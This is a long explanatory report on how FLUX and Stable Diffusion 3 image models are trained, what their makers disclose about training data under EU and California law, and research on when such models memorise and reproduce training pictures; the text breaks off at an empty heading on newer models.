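There is much less to check for FLUX.2. The European Open Source AI Index found a blog post but no preprint or peer-reviewed paper. In that post, Black Forest Labs describes a rectified-flow transformer coupled to a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. The Mistral model handles both text and pictures, and Black Forest Labs credits it with giving FLUX.2 knowledge of the world. FLUX.2 combines up to ten reference pictures and works at up to 4 megapixels.

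Black Forest Labs also retrained the autoencoder from scratch and published a technical report on it. The report, *representation comparison*, describes a three-way trade-off between making a latent easy for the main network to learn, preserving the picture well and keeping the latent small. Improving one of these tends to harm another. The report covers only the autoencoder and doesn't document how the company trained the full FLUX.2 model.

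A published paper describes the method behind FLUX 3, but not the model itself. *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis* (Chefer, Esser and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of ordinary flow matching. When the whole picture is equally noisy, a network can often clean up a patch using the patches around it, without learning much about what the picture shows. Other developers had tackled this by training the generator to match the internal features of a separate image-recognition network. Chefer and colleagues found that using a stronger recognition network could make the generated pictures worse.

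Their alternative, Self-Flow, gives different patches of one picture two different noise levels. A slowly updated copy of the network, the teacher, receives the same picture with all patches at the lower level. The network being trained has to predict the usual velocity and also the teacher's internal features:

total loss = flow-matching loss + γ × feature-prediction loss

where γ sets the weight of the second task. To do well, the network has to use the cleaner patches to infer what is in the noisier ones.

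On text-to-image generation, Self-Flow reached an FID of 3.61, against 3.92 for the leading method that uses an outside recognition network, and got there about 2.8 times faster. These models had around 625 million parameters and were trained on 20 million captioned pictures, so the experiments were far smaller than commercial training runs.

Black Forest Labs says FLUX 3 builds on Self-Flow with far more computation and data. In its launch announcement, the company reported a significant improvement over earlier FLUX models on still images, in tests it called preliminary. *FLUX 3 Model Overview*, a community post on Hugging Face, notes that the company had not disclosed the number of parameters at launch. FLUX 3 probably still learns velocities along straight lines, since the method in the Self-Flow paper does and the company calls FLUX 3 a flow-matching model, but the exact loss and timestep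 schedule are not public.

### Other flow-matching models, and where FLUX ranks

Several other developers now train their image models this way. Hugging Face's *Releases* page for Diffusers, a widely used software library for running such models, describes Ideogram 4 and Krea 2 as flow-matching text-to-image models. It also describes Krea 2 as a single-stream MM-DiT, which has joint attention but no separate weights for text.

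*Training Design for Text-to-Image Models*, published on Hugging Face by the photo-editing company Photoroom, describes the baseline for the company's much smaller PRX model as "a pure Flow Matching" setup. The baseline has 1.2 billion parameters and is also single-stream. Photoroom trained it on latents from FLUX's autoencoder, so it adopted part of FLUX as well as the training method.

The newest FLUX model, FLUX 3.1 Image, does well in outside rankings. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, rates image models by Elo, a system borrowed from chess that turns people's choices between pairs of pictures into a score. On December 3, 2026, Black Forest Labs announced that FLUX 3.1 Image ranked 14 places above FLUX 3 Image in third-party Elo rankings, and ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2.1. Black Forest Labs claims better quality than "almost every other model", which implies at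 least one rival still ranks higher.

FLUX 3 Image Klein ranked first among models with public weights in Black Forest Labs' internal tests. It scored 91 Elo points higher than the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 [klein], so by the standard formula people would prefer its picture about 63% of the time. Neither ranking isolates the effect of rectified flow, because the models also differ in size, training pictures and text encoders, and at least one model that FLUX 3 Image Klein beat, Krea 2, also uses flow matching.

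## What pictures were the models trained on, and what must their makers disclose?

Stability AI and Black Forest Labs have both described the kinds of sources they use, such as public websites, purchased datasets and pictures made by other models, but they have named very few of the collections. Photographers therefore have no list to check for their own pictures. The European Union and California now require developers to disclose some information about their training data, but not to list individual pictures.

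### How developers collect billions of pictures

The best-documented large collection is LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. It consists of about 5.85 billion web addresses of pictures, each with a caption, but does not include the pictures themselves.

LAION started from Common Crawl, a public archive of automatically collected web pages. Websites often give pictures a short description, called alt text, for blind readers and search engines. LAION's programs extracted the address of every picture with alt text on the archived pages, used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its description, and dropped the poor matches. Developers who want to train on the resulting list must download the pictures from the original websites.

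The wedding picture could enter such a list without anyone choosing it. The photographer would only have to post it with the alt text "bride and groom outside the town hall". If the photographer later deletes the picture, new downloads fail, but developers who already have a copy keep it. If ten other sites repost it, it can appear in the list under ten more addresses.

Nobody checked all the pictures before LAION published its list of image links. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that it suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them. LAION took the dataset offline, and in August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed. This did not change models already trained on the old version.

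### Is LAION behind these models?

Stable Diffusion's developers named LAION as the source of the training images for the first two generations. When Stability AI released the next model, SDXL, in 2023, its researchers mentioned only "an internal dataset".

The Stable Diffusion 3 paper also omits the source of the pictures used in the large training runs, though it describes how they were filtered. Esser and colleagues named ImageNet and CC12M, but used them for the 61-way comparison and other small experiments.

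One of Stable Diffusion 3's three text encoders is a CLIP model that the OpenCLIP project trained on the English part of LAION-5B. Whether the main network was also trained on LAION pictures is unconfirmed. That is a reasonable guess, since Stability AI had used LAION before and says it uses open datasets, but a court or a researcher would need more evidence. The guess is weaker for FLUX, because its main link to Stable Diffusion 3 is that some of the same people worked on both.

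### What Stability AI has disclosed

The filters described in the Stable Diffusion 3 paper removed near-duplicates, sexually explicit pictures, and pictures that an automatic system rated low on aesthetics. Professional photographs and illustrations tend to look more polished than snapshots, so the aesthetic filter probably raised their share of the training data, and with it the share of pictures whose owners sell them for a living.

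According to the model card (the description published with a model's weights) for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Stability AI trained the model first on 1 billion images, then on 30 million chosen for visual quality, and used another 3 million to match people's preferences. The card describes the data as synthetic and "filtered publicly available" data. The card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large describes the data in nearly the same words but gives no numbers.

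Each large run in the paper used about 2 billion pictures, counting repeats. If the collection held 1 billion, each picture came up about twice on average during that stage. Pictures with duplicates that the filter missed came up more often.

In a transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025, when both versions came out, Stability AI lists three sources of data for its models in general: publicly available internet data, data from partnerships, and synthetic data from its own researchers. For image, video and 3D models, it mentions open datasets and "responsibly sourced" public websites, but does not explain what makes a website responsibly sourced. The company says it avoids the dark web and adult sites and does not intentionally collect paywalled data.

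Stability AI also checked "a subset" of its current training data for known abuse images, using lists of digital fingerprints from two child-protection organisations. It found none, but the check couldn't detect abuse images in the rest of the data or any missing from the lists.

### The opt-out scheme for Stable Diffusion 3

In December 2022 Stability AI announced that artists could keep their work out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 3. The start-up Spawning ran the scheme through its website Have I Been Trained?, where people could search LAION-5B for their pictures and mark the ones they wanted removed. By March 2023 Spawning had counted about 80 million opted-out works. Most came from agreements with large platforms such as Shutterstock and ArtStation, and relatively few from artists who had searched for their own pictures.

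The opt-out scheme required artists to exclude their pictures themselves. If an artist had never heard of it, their pictures stayed in the training data by default, and marking a picture at one web address did not exclude copies at other addresses. The scheme also came too late for the models that Stability AI had already released.

The opt-out's effect on the finished model is unclear. None of the three filters that Esser and colleagues describe for the large runs is for opt-outs. Stability AI may have removed the works at an earlier stage, but the paper gives no count of removed pictures to compare with Spawning's 80 million. People had searched LAION-5B for works to opt out, so if Stability AI used other collections, it would have had to match those works to pictures at different web addresses. An artist who opted out in 2023 therefore had only the company's promise to rely on. Whether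 an opt-out legally binds a developer depends on the country and on how the artist expressed it.

### What EU law requires

Article 53 of the EU AI Act, which has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, gives the makers of general-purpose AI models four main duties. They must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. The copyright policy must cover how the developer identifies and respects opt-outs.

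Releasing a model as open source removes only the first two duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, this exception covers only free and open-source licences that let people use, modify and distribute the model. The public FLUX.2 [dev] weights have a non-commercial licence, so they probably don't qualify. The European Commission's *Recital 104* page explains that the other two duties remain because publishing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal much about its dataset or how the developer complied with copyright.

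Image generators can count as general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets an indicative threshold of more than 10²³ arithmetic operations in training for models with abilities such as turning text into pictures. FLUX 3's maker treats that model as covered. The largest Stable Diffusion 3 model could fall on either side of the threshold. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token, which gives about 4 × 10²² for 8 billion weights, 2 billion pictures and about 410 tokens per picture with its caption. That is less than half the threshold, but later training at higher resolution adds to the total. The 2-billion-parameter model that Stability AI released first is much less likely to reach the threshold.

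The Commission wrote a form for the summary, which it explains in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). How much a developer must disclose depends on where the data came from:

- **Public datasets:** the developer names every large one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as images.
- **Licensed data:** the developer only has to state that licences exist and what type of data they cover.
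- **Other private datasets:** the developer names them only if they are already publicly known, and otherwise describes them in general terms.
- **Data from crawling:** the developer names its crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) and the websites that supplied the most content. Large companies list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller ones list the top 5% or 1,000 domains.
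- **User data and synthetic data:** the developer states whether it used them, and which AI models on the market produced the synthetic data.

Developers report the total number of images in one of three very broad bands, the highest of which is "more than 1 billion images". They do not have to list individual works, because the Commission thought that would go beyond a "summary" and wanted to protect trade secrets. If a website is too small to be listed, the Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rightholders on request whether they scraped it.

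Developers can also sign a voluntary code of practice. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to write a copyright policy, respect paywalls and machine-readable opt-outs when they crawl the web, limit infringing outputs, and accept complaints from rightholders. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Black Forest Labs has signed. Stability AI was not on the list of signatories in September 2026. A company that doesn't sign still has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it meets them.

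### What the FLUX 3 summary reveals

The most detailed public account of any FLUX model's training data is the form Black Forest Labs completed for FLUX 3, the *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). It reports more than 1 billion images, the form's top size band, and more than a million hours of video. The company acquired some of the data as late as June 2026.

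The wedding picture could have entered the training data in several ways, including through a public dataset. Black Forest Labs used public collections of text, images and video, but it lists no large ones and names only Egocentric-100K, as an example. Taken literally, this means no public dataset exceeded the 3% limit, so there must have been at least 34 for each type of data, and the photographer would have to guess which one contained the picture.

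The picture could also have come from a company that sells data. Black Forest Labs reports agreements with rightholders or their representatives, and with data suppliers. It names none of these parties and describes the supplier agreements as "confidential commercial agreements".

The couple could also have uploaded the picture themselves. Black Forest Labs may have trained on what customers sent to FLUX through its API unless they opted out, and it ticked both text and images for this category. The company says it filters the data to reduce personal information. FLUX 3 was also trained partly on pictures generated by FLUX.1, FLUX.2 and unreleased models, so something from an older training set could have reached it indirectly, even if the original picture did not.

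Black Forest Labs answered "no" when asked whether it, or anyone acting for it, had used crawlers. The answer matters because the form requires website names only for crawled data. If another company crawls the web and sells the result, the buyer can complete the form correctly without naming any websites. Much of the code's copyright chapter likewise concerns what signatories do when they crawl.

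Black Forest Labs uses a US government list of piracy sites as a "signal" when it decides what to exclude. This suggests that the company has a record of which websites at least some of its data came from, so it may be able to give photographers more information than the form provides.

The form also includes a question about how the developer respected opt-outs. Black Forest Labs wrote that its suppliers "implement a variety of measures to comply with applicable laws", but didn't name any. Adobe wrote in its own form for the Firefly image generator that it had not relied on the EU's text and data mining exception, which allows copying for automated analysis unless the rightholder opts out. Photographers can learn which legal argument Adobe is making from its answer, but they can't learn this about Black Forest Labs from the answer it gave.

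AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries from A+ to F. One grade is for transparency and the other for how useful the summary is to people who want to exercise their rights. Its grades for image generators as of early December 2026 include these:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Bria FIBO | B+ | A+ |
| Adobe Firefly | C+ | B+ |
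| FLUX 3 | B | C |
| Microsoft MAI-Image-2.6 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI GPT Images 2.0 | C+ | D+ |
| Midjourney (image and video models) | D | D+ |

FLUX 3 does fairly well compared with most competitors, partly because they do poorly. In AI Accountability Lab's detailed scores, Black Forest Labs got 76% for transparency and 59% for usefulness overall, but only 22% for usefulness in the section on opt-outs and illegal content. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticizes all the developers for not naming the specific websites they crawled.

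### Which models are covered, and who checks

For models that reached the EU market before August 2, 2025, developers generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and FLUX.1 Kontext all came out before the 2025 cutoff. If they count as general-purpose models, their makers don't yet have to publish anything about them under this rule.

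The law firm Slaughter and May points out that the summary for a newer model is due by the time the model goes on the EU market. Black Forest Labs says FLUX 3 went on the EU market on July 16, 2026. It dated version 1.0 of the summary August 1, about two weeks later and one day before the Commission could start enforcing the rule.

FLUX.2 came out in November 2025, after the duty took effect. In an analysis it calls preliminary, the AI Accountability Lab could not find a summary for FLUX.2 and lists four versions, [dev], [pro], [max] and Klein, as missing one. The FLUX 3 form names only FLUX 3, but Black Forest Labs adds that it may distil or fine-tune the model and release the results as part of the same family. It is unclear whether this covers FLUX 3 Image Klein and FLUX 3.1 Image.

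The lab lists no Stability AI model among either the summaries it found or those it considers missing. Older models have a later deadline, which would explain the absence of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrections and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn. Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed other parts of the AI Act but left these powers unchanged, according to Wilson Sonsini. The AI Office checks whether a developer has filled in the form properly but does not investigate whether a particular picture was in the training set.

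The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies that week how they comply with EU copyright rules. The recipients included companies that had published no summary or had not answered earlier informal questions. The Commission didn't name them, so it is not public whether Black Forest Labs or Stability AI received a request.

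The rules may still change. The European Commission ran a consultation on possible copyright reforms until November 3, 2026. *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (The Brussels Times, 2026) lists the use of protected works in AI as one of the consultation's four subjects.

### California's disclosure law

California's law, AB 2013, reaches further back, to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians. Every model in both families was released in that period. Under section 3111 of the California Civil Code, developers had to post documentation about these systems' training data by January 1, 2026. According to PYMNTS's *California Law Will Require AI Developers to Disclose Training Data*, the documentation has to cover the sources and size of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal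 data, and when the developer collected them.

In practice, a developer needs to disclose very little. The law requires a "high-level summary" without defining the term, and Conventus Law, a legal news site, notes that the law provides no compliance mechanism.

Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) covers the whole FLUX family in three short paragraphs. It lists data bought privately from third parties, data from labelling services and paid contractors, usage data, synthetic data and material the company made itself. It gives the size as "billions of tokens", which doesn't show how many pictures there were. The company says it minimises personal data, but the disclosure doesn't state whether the datasets include copyrighted works.

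Black Forest Labs says it began collecting data in about 2024. It launched FLUX.1 that August, so it had perhaps a few months to assemble a training set and probably relied heavily on existing collections. The page mentions no public datasets, although the FLUX 3 form does. The company last revised the page in June 2026, a few weeks before FLUX 3, so either it started using public datasets with that model or the page leaves them out.

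A developer can easily disclose more, as Databricks' *California AB 2013 Disclosure* shows. It covers an image generator released in June 2024, names the photo agency Shutterstock as the source of the training data, and confirms that the roughly 550 million licensed images include copyrighted material. A photographer who sells through Shutterstock would at least know whom to ask about whether their pictures were used.

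## Why does a rectified-flow model not simply return its training pictures?

Training pushes the network towards the average velocity over all the training pictures, and for a finite collection that average has an exact formula. A network that matched the formula perfectly would have the lowest possible training loss, but it would be useless as a generator because it would turn practically every noise sample into a copy of a training picture.

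### The exact solution

Suppose the collection holds n pictures, x₁ to xₙ. If a noisy latent z came from picture xᵢ, then z = (1 − t)xᵢ + tε, so z lies in a bell curve centred on (1 − t)xᵢ with standard deviation t. The closer z is to that centre, the more likely it is that xᵢ was the source. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each picture is

wᵢ = exp(−‖z − (1 − t)xᵢ‖² / 2t²) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all n pictures)

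The best guess at the picture, x̂, is the average of the training pictures with these probabilities as weights:

x̂ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The conversion from picture to velocity given earlier then yields the velocity with the lowest loss:

v(z, t) = (z − x̂)/t

Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025), in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, prove the formula for a finite training set.

The sampler's last step has length t, so this velocity moves z to z − t × (z − x̂)/t, which equals x̂. When t is small, the division by t² in the weights turns small differences in distance into very large differences in probability. The nearest training picture then has practically all the weight, and x̂ is that picture. Bertrand and colleagues credit Gao and Li's *How Do Flow Matching Models Memorize and Generalize in Sample Data Subspaces?* (2024) with the formal proof that only training pictures can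 come out.

With two one-number "pictures", +1 and −1, the formula becomes

x̂ = tanh(z(1 − t)/t²)

where tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. At z = 0.2 and t = 0.5, x̂ is 0.38, so the formula gives +1 a probability of 69%. At the same z but t = 0.1, x̂ is 1.00 and the other picture no longer matters. The table follows a path from z = 0.2 at t = 0.5 in steps of 0.1.

| t | z | Best guess x̂ |
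|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | |

Real pictures consist of thousands of numbers, and the differences in distance add up across them, so a single picture dominates the velocity much earlier. Bertrand and colleagues computed the exact velocity for the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, which are 32 by 32 pixels each. The velocity pointed almost exactly at a single picture before t had fallen from 1 to 0.8.

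The effect should be stronger still for latents as large as those of Stable Diffusion 3, which have about 262,000 numbers. As a rough calculation, suppose two unrelated latents have a squared difference of about 2 per number. At t = 0.9, the wrong picture is then about e³²⁰⁰ times less likely than the true source. A billion wrong pictures together offset only a factor of e²¹. A bigger collection therefore does not stop the exact solution from returning training pictures, unless the collection grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

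Developers want the model to learn the average velocity over all plausible pictures, not just over the training set, which is only a sample of them. The loss does not distinguish between these two averages. If real models make new pictures, it must be because they do not fully minimise the loss.

### How networks miss the exact solution

The training target is noisy because the program compares the network's output with the velocity of one randomly drawn line, not with the average velocity. J. J. Vastola, who studied this effect in diffusion models, suggested that the noise keeps a model from copying. Bertrand and colleagues tested the idea by replacing the single line with a weighted average over 128, 256 or 1,000 training pictures, which is much closer to the exact velocity. The models got slightly better on new pictures, so noisy targets are probably not what prevents copying.

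The same team then trained a 34-million-parameter network on sets of 10 to 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. With 10 pictures, the network matched the exact velocity closely and generated copies. The match got worse as the set grew, and from about 3,000 pictures the outputs were clearly further from their nearest training pictures. A good score on FID, a measure of image quality, is not evidence that a model's outputs are original. The model trained on 1,000 pictures had a good FID even against pictures it had never seen, but it was still copying its training pictures.

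The network missed the exact velocity mainly around t = 0.85 and close to t = 0. To find out which error mattered, Bertrand and colleagues started generating pictures with the exact formula and switched to the trained network partway. When they switched at t = 0.8, the pictures were as original as those the network generated alone. When they switched at t = 0.6, the pictures were almost the same as training pictures, even though the network handled all the remaining steps. For these small pictures, the early steps, when the picture is still mostly noise, determine whether the model copies.

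The network does not match the exact formula for several reasons. It may be too small to represent the formula, which has to store every training picture. It is also biased towards smooth functions. Networks tend to learn a function's broad shape first and its sharp details much later, and the exact velocity has many sharp details because, at low noise, it changes abruptly wherever the nearest training picture changes. Finally, developers stop training long before the network has learned all these details.

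Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured how long the last stage takes. They trained ordinary diffusion models on 128 to 32,768 greyscale, 32-by-32-pixel photographs of celebrities' faces from the CelebA dataset. They counted an output as a copy if it was less than a third as far from its nearest training picture as from the second nearest.

With a network of 4 million parameters, quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the collection. Copying began after about 300 steps per picture in the collection, which would be around 300,000 steps for 1,000 pictures and 3 million for 10,000. Between these points, the model makes good pictures without copying. These figures imply that with fewer than roughly 330 pictures, copying starts before the quality is good.

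Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying begins later with larger collections even when every model has seen each picture equally often, which they ensured by using the whole collection in every training step. They attribute the delay to the exact solution, which becomes more jagged as the collection grows and so takes longer to learn. Doubling the network's width halved both the time it took to produce good pictures and the time before it began copying, so a larger model on the same schedule starts copying sooner. Their theory predicts that if the collection is large enough for a given network, the network won't copy however long it trains.

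Each step in these experiments used up to 512 pictures, so for all but the smallest collections the program had used every picture about 150,000 times when copying began. If the Stable Diffusion 3 collection held a billion pictures, the large runs used each one about twice. This is reassuring for an average picture, but the figures are not directly comparable, because the Stable Diffusion 3 network is 2,000 times larger and the experiments used a simple optimiser that needs many more steps than the one most developers choose.

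### Why some pictures are at greater risk

One model can copy some training pictures and generalise from others, which an average doesn't show. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) derives a criterion for memorisation that depends on how densely the training pictures cover the neighbourhood of a given picture. The model blends similar pictures into something new when there are many of them, but tends to memorise an isolated picture. A billion training pictures probably include many like the bride and groom outside the town hall, but may include none like a photograph of an unusual sculpture.

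Repeating a picture in the training data also raises the risk that the model will return it. If +1 appears three times in the two-picture collection and −1 once, the exact solution sends three quarters of all noise samples to +1. In training, mistakes on +1 count three times as much as mistakes on −1, so a network with limited capacity is more likely to fit +1 closely.

How much repetition matters depends on the rest of the training data. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Background Gradients Shape Memorization in Flow Matching* by training small transformers on CIFAR-10 with flow matching. Across 75 training runs, they included each of 30 target pictures 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. They also varied the number of different pictures from the target's category, from 25 to 400, while keeping the total size of the training set the same.

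They then generated 2,000 pictures per category from each model. A target counted as extracted if at least one output was closer to it than 99% of comparable pictures outside the training set are to their nearest reference picture. Among targets that appeared four times, the share extracted fell from 100% with 25 different background pictures to 6.7% with 400.

A second experiment tested the variety of background pictures separately from their quantity. With 25 background pictures used once each, the models reproduced 86.0% of the targets. Repeating those 25 pictures 16 times, for a total of 400, lowered the share only to 80.7%, while using 400 different pictures lowered it to 18.0%.

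Part of that gap could arise because the model with the varied background learned more slowly. After 10,000 steps, a classifier recognised the intended category in only 56.6% of its pictures. When Yin and colleagues trained it for twice as long, this rose to 80.0%, and the share of targets extracted rose from 18.0% to 30.0%, still far below the 78.0% for the model with the repetitive background. Variety therefore does protect the targets, though longer training reduces that protection.

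To find the mechanism, the researchers trained pairs of models that were identical except that only one in each pair was trained on the targets. Learning a target shifts the weights, and later training on other pictures tends to push them back, more strongly when this background is varied. When the researchers removed the targets and continued training, the model with the repetitive background kept 35% of what it had specifically learned about them, and the one with the varied background kept 14%.

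They also swapped this push between the two backgrounds while still showing the targets. In the model with the repetitive background, the share of outputs that copied a target fell from 2.5% to 1.6%. In the other model it rose from 0.4% to 1.2%. The swap accounted for about 40% of the difference between the backgrounds, so the push is a partial cause.

Copies that differed in brightness, contrast or pixel noise had about as much effect as exact copies. Ten reposts of the wedding picture with different filters could therefore have nearly the same effect as ten identical files, so a deduplication program has to account for altered copies too.

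These results suggest that the average picture in the main training run is at much lower risk than pictures with many duplicates or few neighbours. Later training stages on smaller collections, such as the 30 million pictures Stability AI selected for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, could carry more risk. The risk is probably highest when a user trains a downloaded model for a long time on a few dozen pictures. None of the experiments tested that case directly, since they all started from untrained networks.

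### Is rectified flow riskier than older diffusion?

Rectified flow and ordinary diffusion have equivalent ideal solutions, so a perfectly trained diffusion model would return its training pictures too. Any difference between the two methods must come from how quickly and how closely a real network approaches that solution.

Timestep sampling could make such a difference. In Rao and Moyer (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, the traces of individual training pictures were strongest around t = 0.5. For numbers with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the covariance between the noisy input z and the velocity ε − x₀ is

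t − (1 − t) = 2t − 1

which is zero at the midpoint. A simple linear rule cannot predict anything there, so the network has to rely on finer structure, some of which belongs to particular training pictures. *Where Flow Matching Leaks* (2026) likewise concludes that the data alone determine where the peak lies, while the design of the model affects only its height.

Rao and Moyer slowed memorisation without making the pictures worse by training less often on the middle timesteps. Stable Diffusion 3's logit-normal rule selects those timesteps more often. This may increase memorisation compared with sampling all timesteps equally, but Rao and Moyer did not test a rule that favours the middle. Stability AI also shifted high-resolution training towards noisier inputs, which makes the effect harder to predict.

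A direct comparison appeared in October 2026. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained the same type of network either by flow matching or as an ordinary diffusion model that predicts noise. They generated 10,000 pictures at each checkpoint and used the same one-third rule for copies as Bonnaire and colleagues. The appendix gives these shares of copies:

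| Training set | Flow matching | Ordinary diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 128 ImageNet pictures | 95.7% after 10,000 steps | 99.8% after 150,000 steps |
| 1,024 ImageNet pictures | 96.2% after 500,000 steps | 19.9% after 2 million steps (peak) |
| 10,240 CelebA faces | about 40% at the end | about 23% at the end |
| 10,240 ImageNet pictures | about 0.1% at the end | about 0% at the end |

In this test, the flow-matching model started copying training pictures sooner than the diffusion model and, on the middle two sets, copied far more of them. Faster learning could explain the first row, but it is unlikely to explain the second, where the diffusion model trained for four times as many steps and still copied far less.

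Several problems limit how much this result can be relied on. The paper contradicts itself, since its main text says the diffusion models reached 100% on every ImageNet set except the one with 4,096 pictures. The two methods also used different samplers, and the paper does not compare copying at equal picture quality. Sule and colleagues say the comparison of training losses needs more study.

Their models also worked directly on the pixels of images no larger than 64 by 64, without captions. On the larger ImageNet set, copying almost disappeared under both methods. The experiment gives reason to suspect that rectified flow memorises more readily when data are scarce, as they are when a user trains a downloaded model further. It provides little evidence about a first training run on a billion pictures, where duplicates and isolated pictures probably matter more than the choice of method.

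## Do Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX reproduce training pictures?

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX probably reproduce at least parts of training pictures. Researchers have recovered recognisable pieces of online shops' product photographs from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1 [schnell], but did not measure how often this happens. Most of the evidence about copying comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model trained on LAION pictures.

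### Copies from Stable Diffusion 1.4

Carlini and colleagues' *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports the best-known search for copied training pictures. They expected repetition to cause copying, so they generated 500 pictures from each of the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training pictures, 175 million in all. According to Sharma and Martiniani's *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), a program then flagged a caption if at least ten of its 500 outputs were nearly identical despite different starting noise. The team compared the flagged outputs with the training set and confirmed 94 copies under a strict limit on pixel differences, and 109 by eye.

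Two other teams chose their captions differently. Somepalli and colleagues, in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), drew 9,000 at random from a set of 12 million pictures that the model had seen late in training. Webster (2023) started from the 2 million most duplicated pairs of picture and caption, and kept the 30,000 that gave the clearest picture after a single denoising step. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2026), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, compare the results:

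| Search | Captions | Pictures per caption | Copies found | Copies per 1,000 captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 350,000 | 500 | 109 | 0.3 |
| Webster | 30,000 | 500 | 153 | 5.1 |
| Somepalli and colleagues | 9,000 | 1 | 170 | 18.9 |

The last column varies by a factor of 60 for the same model. Carlini and colleagues picked the captions most likely to produce copies, but counted only near-exact copies of a whole picture that appeared repeatedly. Somepalli and colleagues also counted outputs that copied just an object or a background, and they accepted matches to any training picture, not only the one paired with the caption. A typical picture in their sample had about 11 duplicates.

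These figures show that the model can reproduce training pictures, and roughly how much searching each team needed to find them. They don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because people rarely type a training caption word for word.

The definition of a copy matters as much as the choice of captions. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) tested 61 pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 is known to have memorised, with 1,826 prompts that trigger them. Only 39 outputs were pixel-level copies, and they reproduced five of the pictures. Most of the other outputs repeated a layout. A common rule flags a picture if any output scores above 0.5 on SSCD, an automatic similarity measure. It flagged 39 of the 61 pictures. Majhi and Bagchi also compared the scores with those of control pictures that the model had not memorised, and counted 36 pictures as copied when they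 used each picture's typical output and about 46 when they used its closest one.

Most of these copies remained after further training. RealisticVision, which users made by training a later version of the same model on their own pictures, still copied 29 of the 36.

### Templates from online shops

Yarkoni and colleagues looked for copies of training pictures that a user could get by accident. Print-on-demand shops sell T-shirts, phone cases and shower curtains with any design on them. The shops' software pastes each design onto the same stock photograph, and other shops repost the results. A collection gathered from the web therefore contains the same fashion model or living room many times, with a different print each time. Programs that look for duplicates had missed many of these variants because the pictures as a whole are not identical.

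The team collected 108 product phrases, such as "unisex T-shirt", from shop websites as they stood in March 2021, shortly before the last web crawl used for LAION-5B. They added a word or two, such as "floral", "galaxy" or "blue", to each phrase so that the print would change and any fixed background would stand out. They generated 11,400 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4. A program masked the printed area and grouped pictures that were nearly identical outside it. The researchers then looked for the original photographs with Google Lens and on the shops' own pages, and inspected many outputs by hand.

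Of the 108 phrases, 43 gave at least one template, for a total of 67. The total rose steadily as the team tried more phrases, so they would probably have found more templates with a longer list.

Some of the templates include real people. The prompt "Abstract Art Unisex T-Shirt" reproduced a clothing model from a shop's product page, whom the researchers could identify by name. Carlini and colleagues had also recovered a portrait of a real person, Ann Graham Lotz, but they used a caption that included her name. The T-shirt prompt contains no name, so a user could easily mistake the face for an invented one.

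Other outputs mixed several sources. In one, a tattoo came from one photograph and the hair from another. Mixing makes copying harder to detect because the output does not closely match any one picture as a whole. An existing automatic detector was right about only 59.5% of the study's outputs.

To see whether people type such phrases, the team searched two collections of real prompts. The phrases appeared in 818 of 1.8 million Stable Diffusion prompts (about one in 2,200) and 12,706 of 7.13 million Midjourney prompts (about one in 560). The researchers ran 35 of the shortest on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 15, including "Walter White wall mural", gave a template. Even if every prompt containing one of the phrases gave a template, those prompts would make up less than 0.05% of the Stable Diffusion collection. Other wordings may trigger other pictures, so copying in general could be more common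 than this.

### The same phrases on newer models

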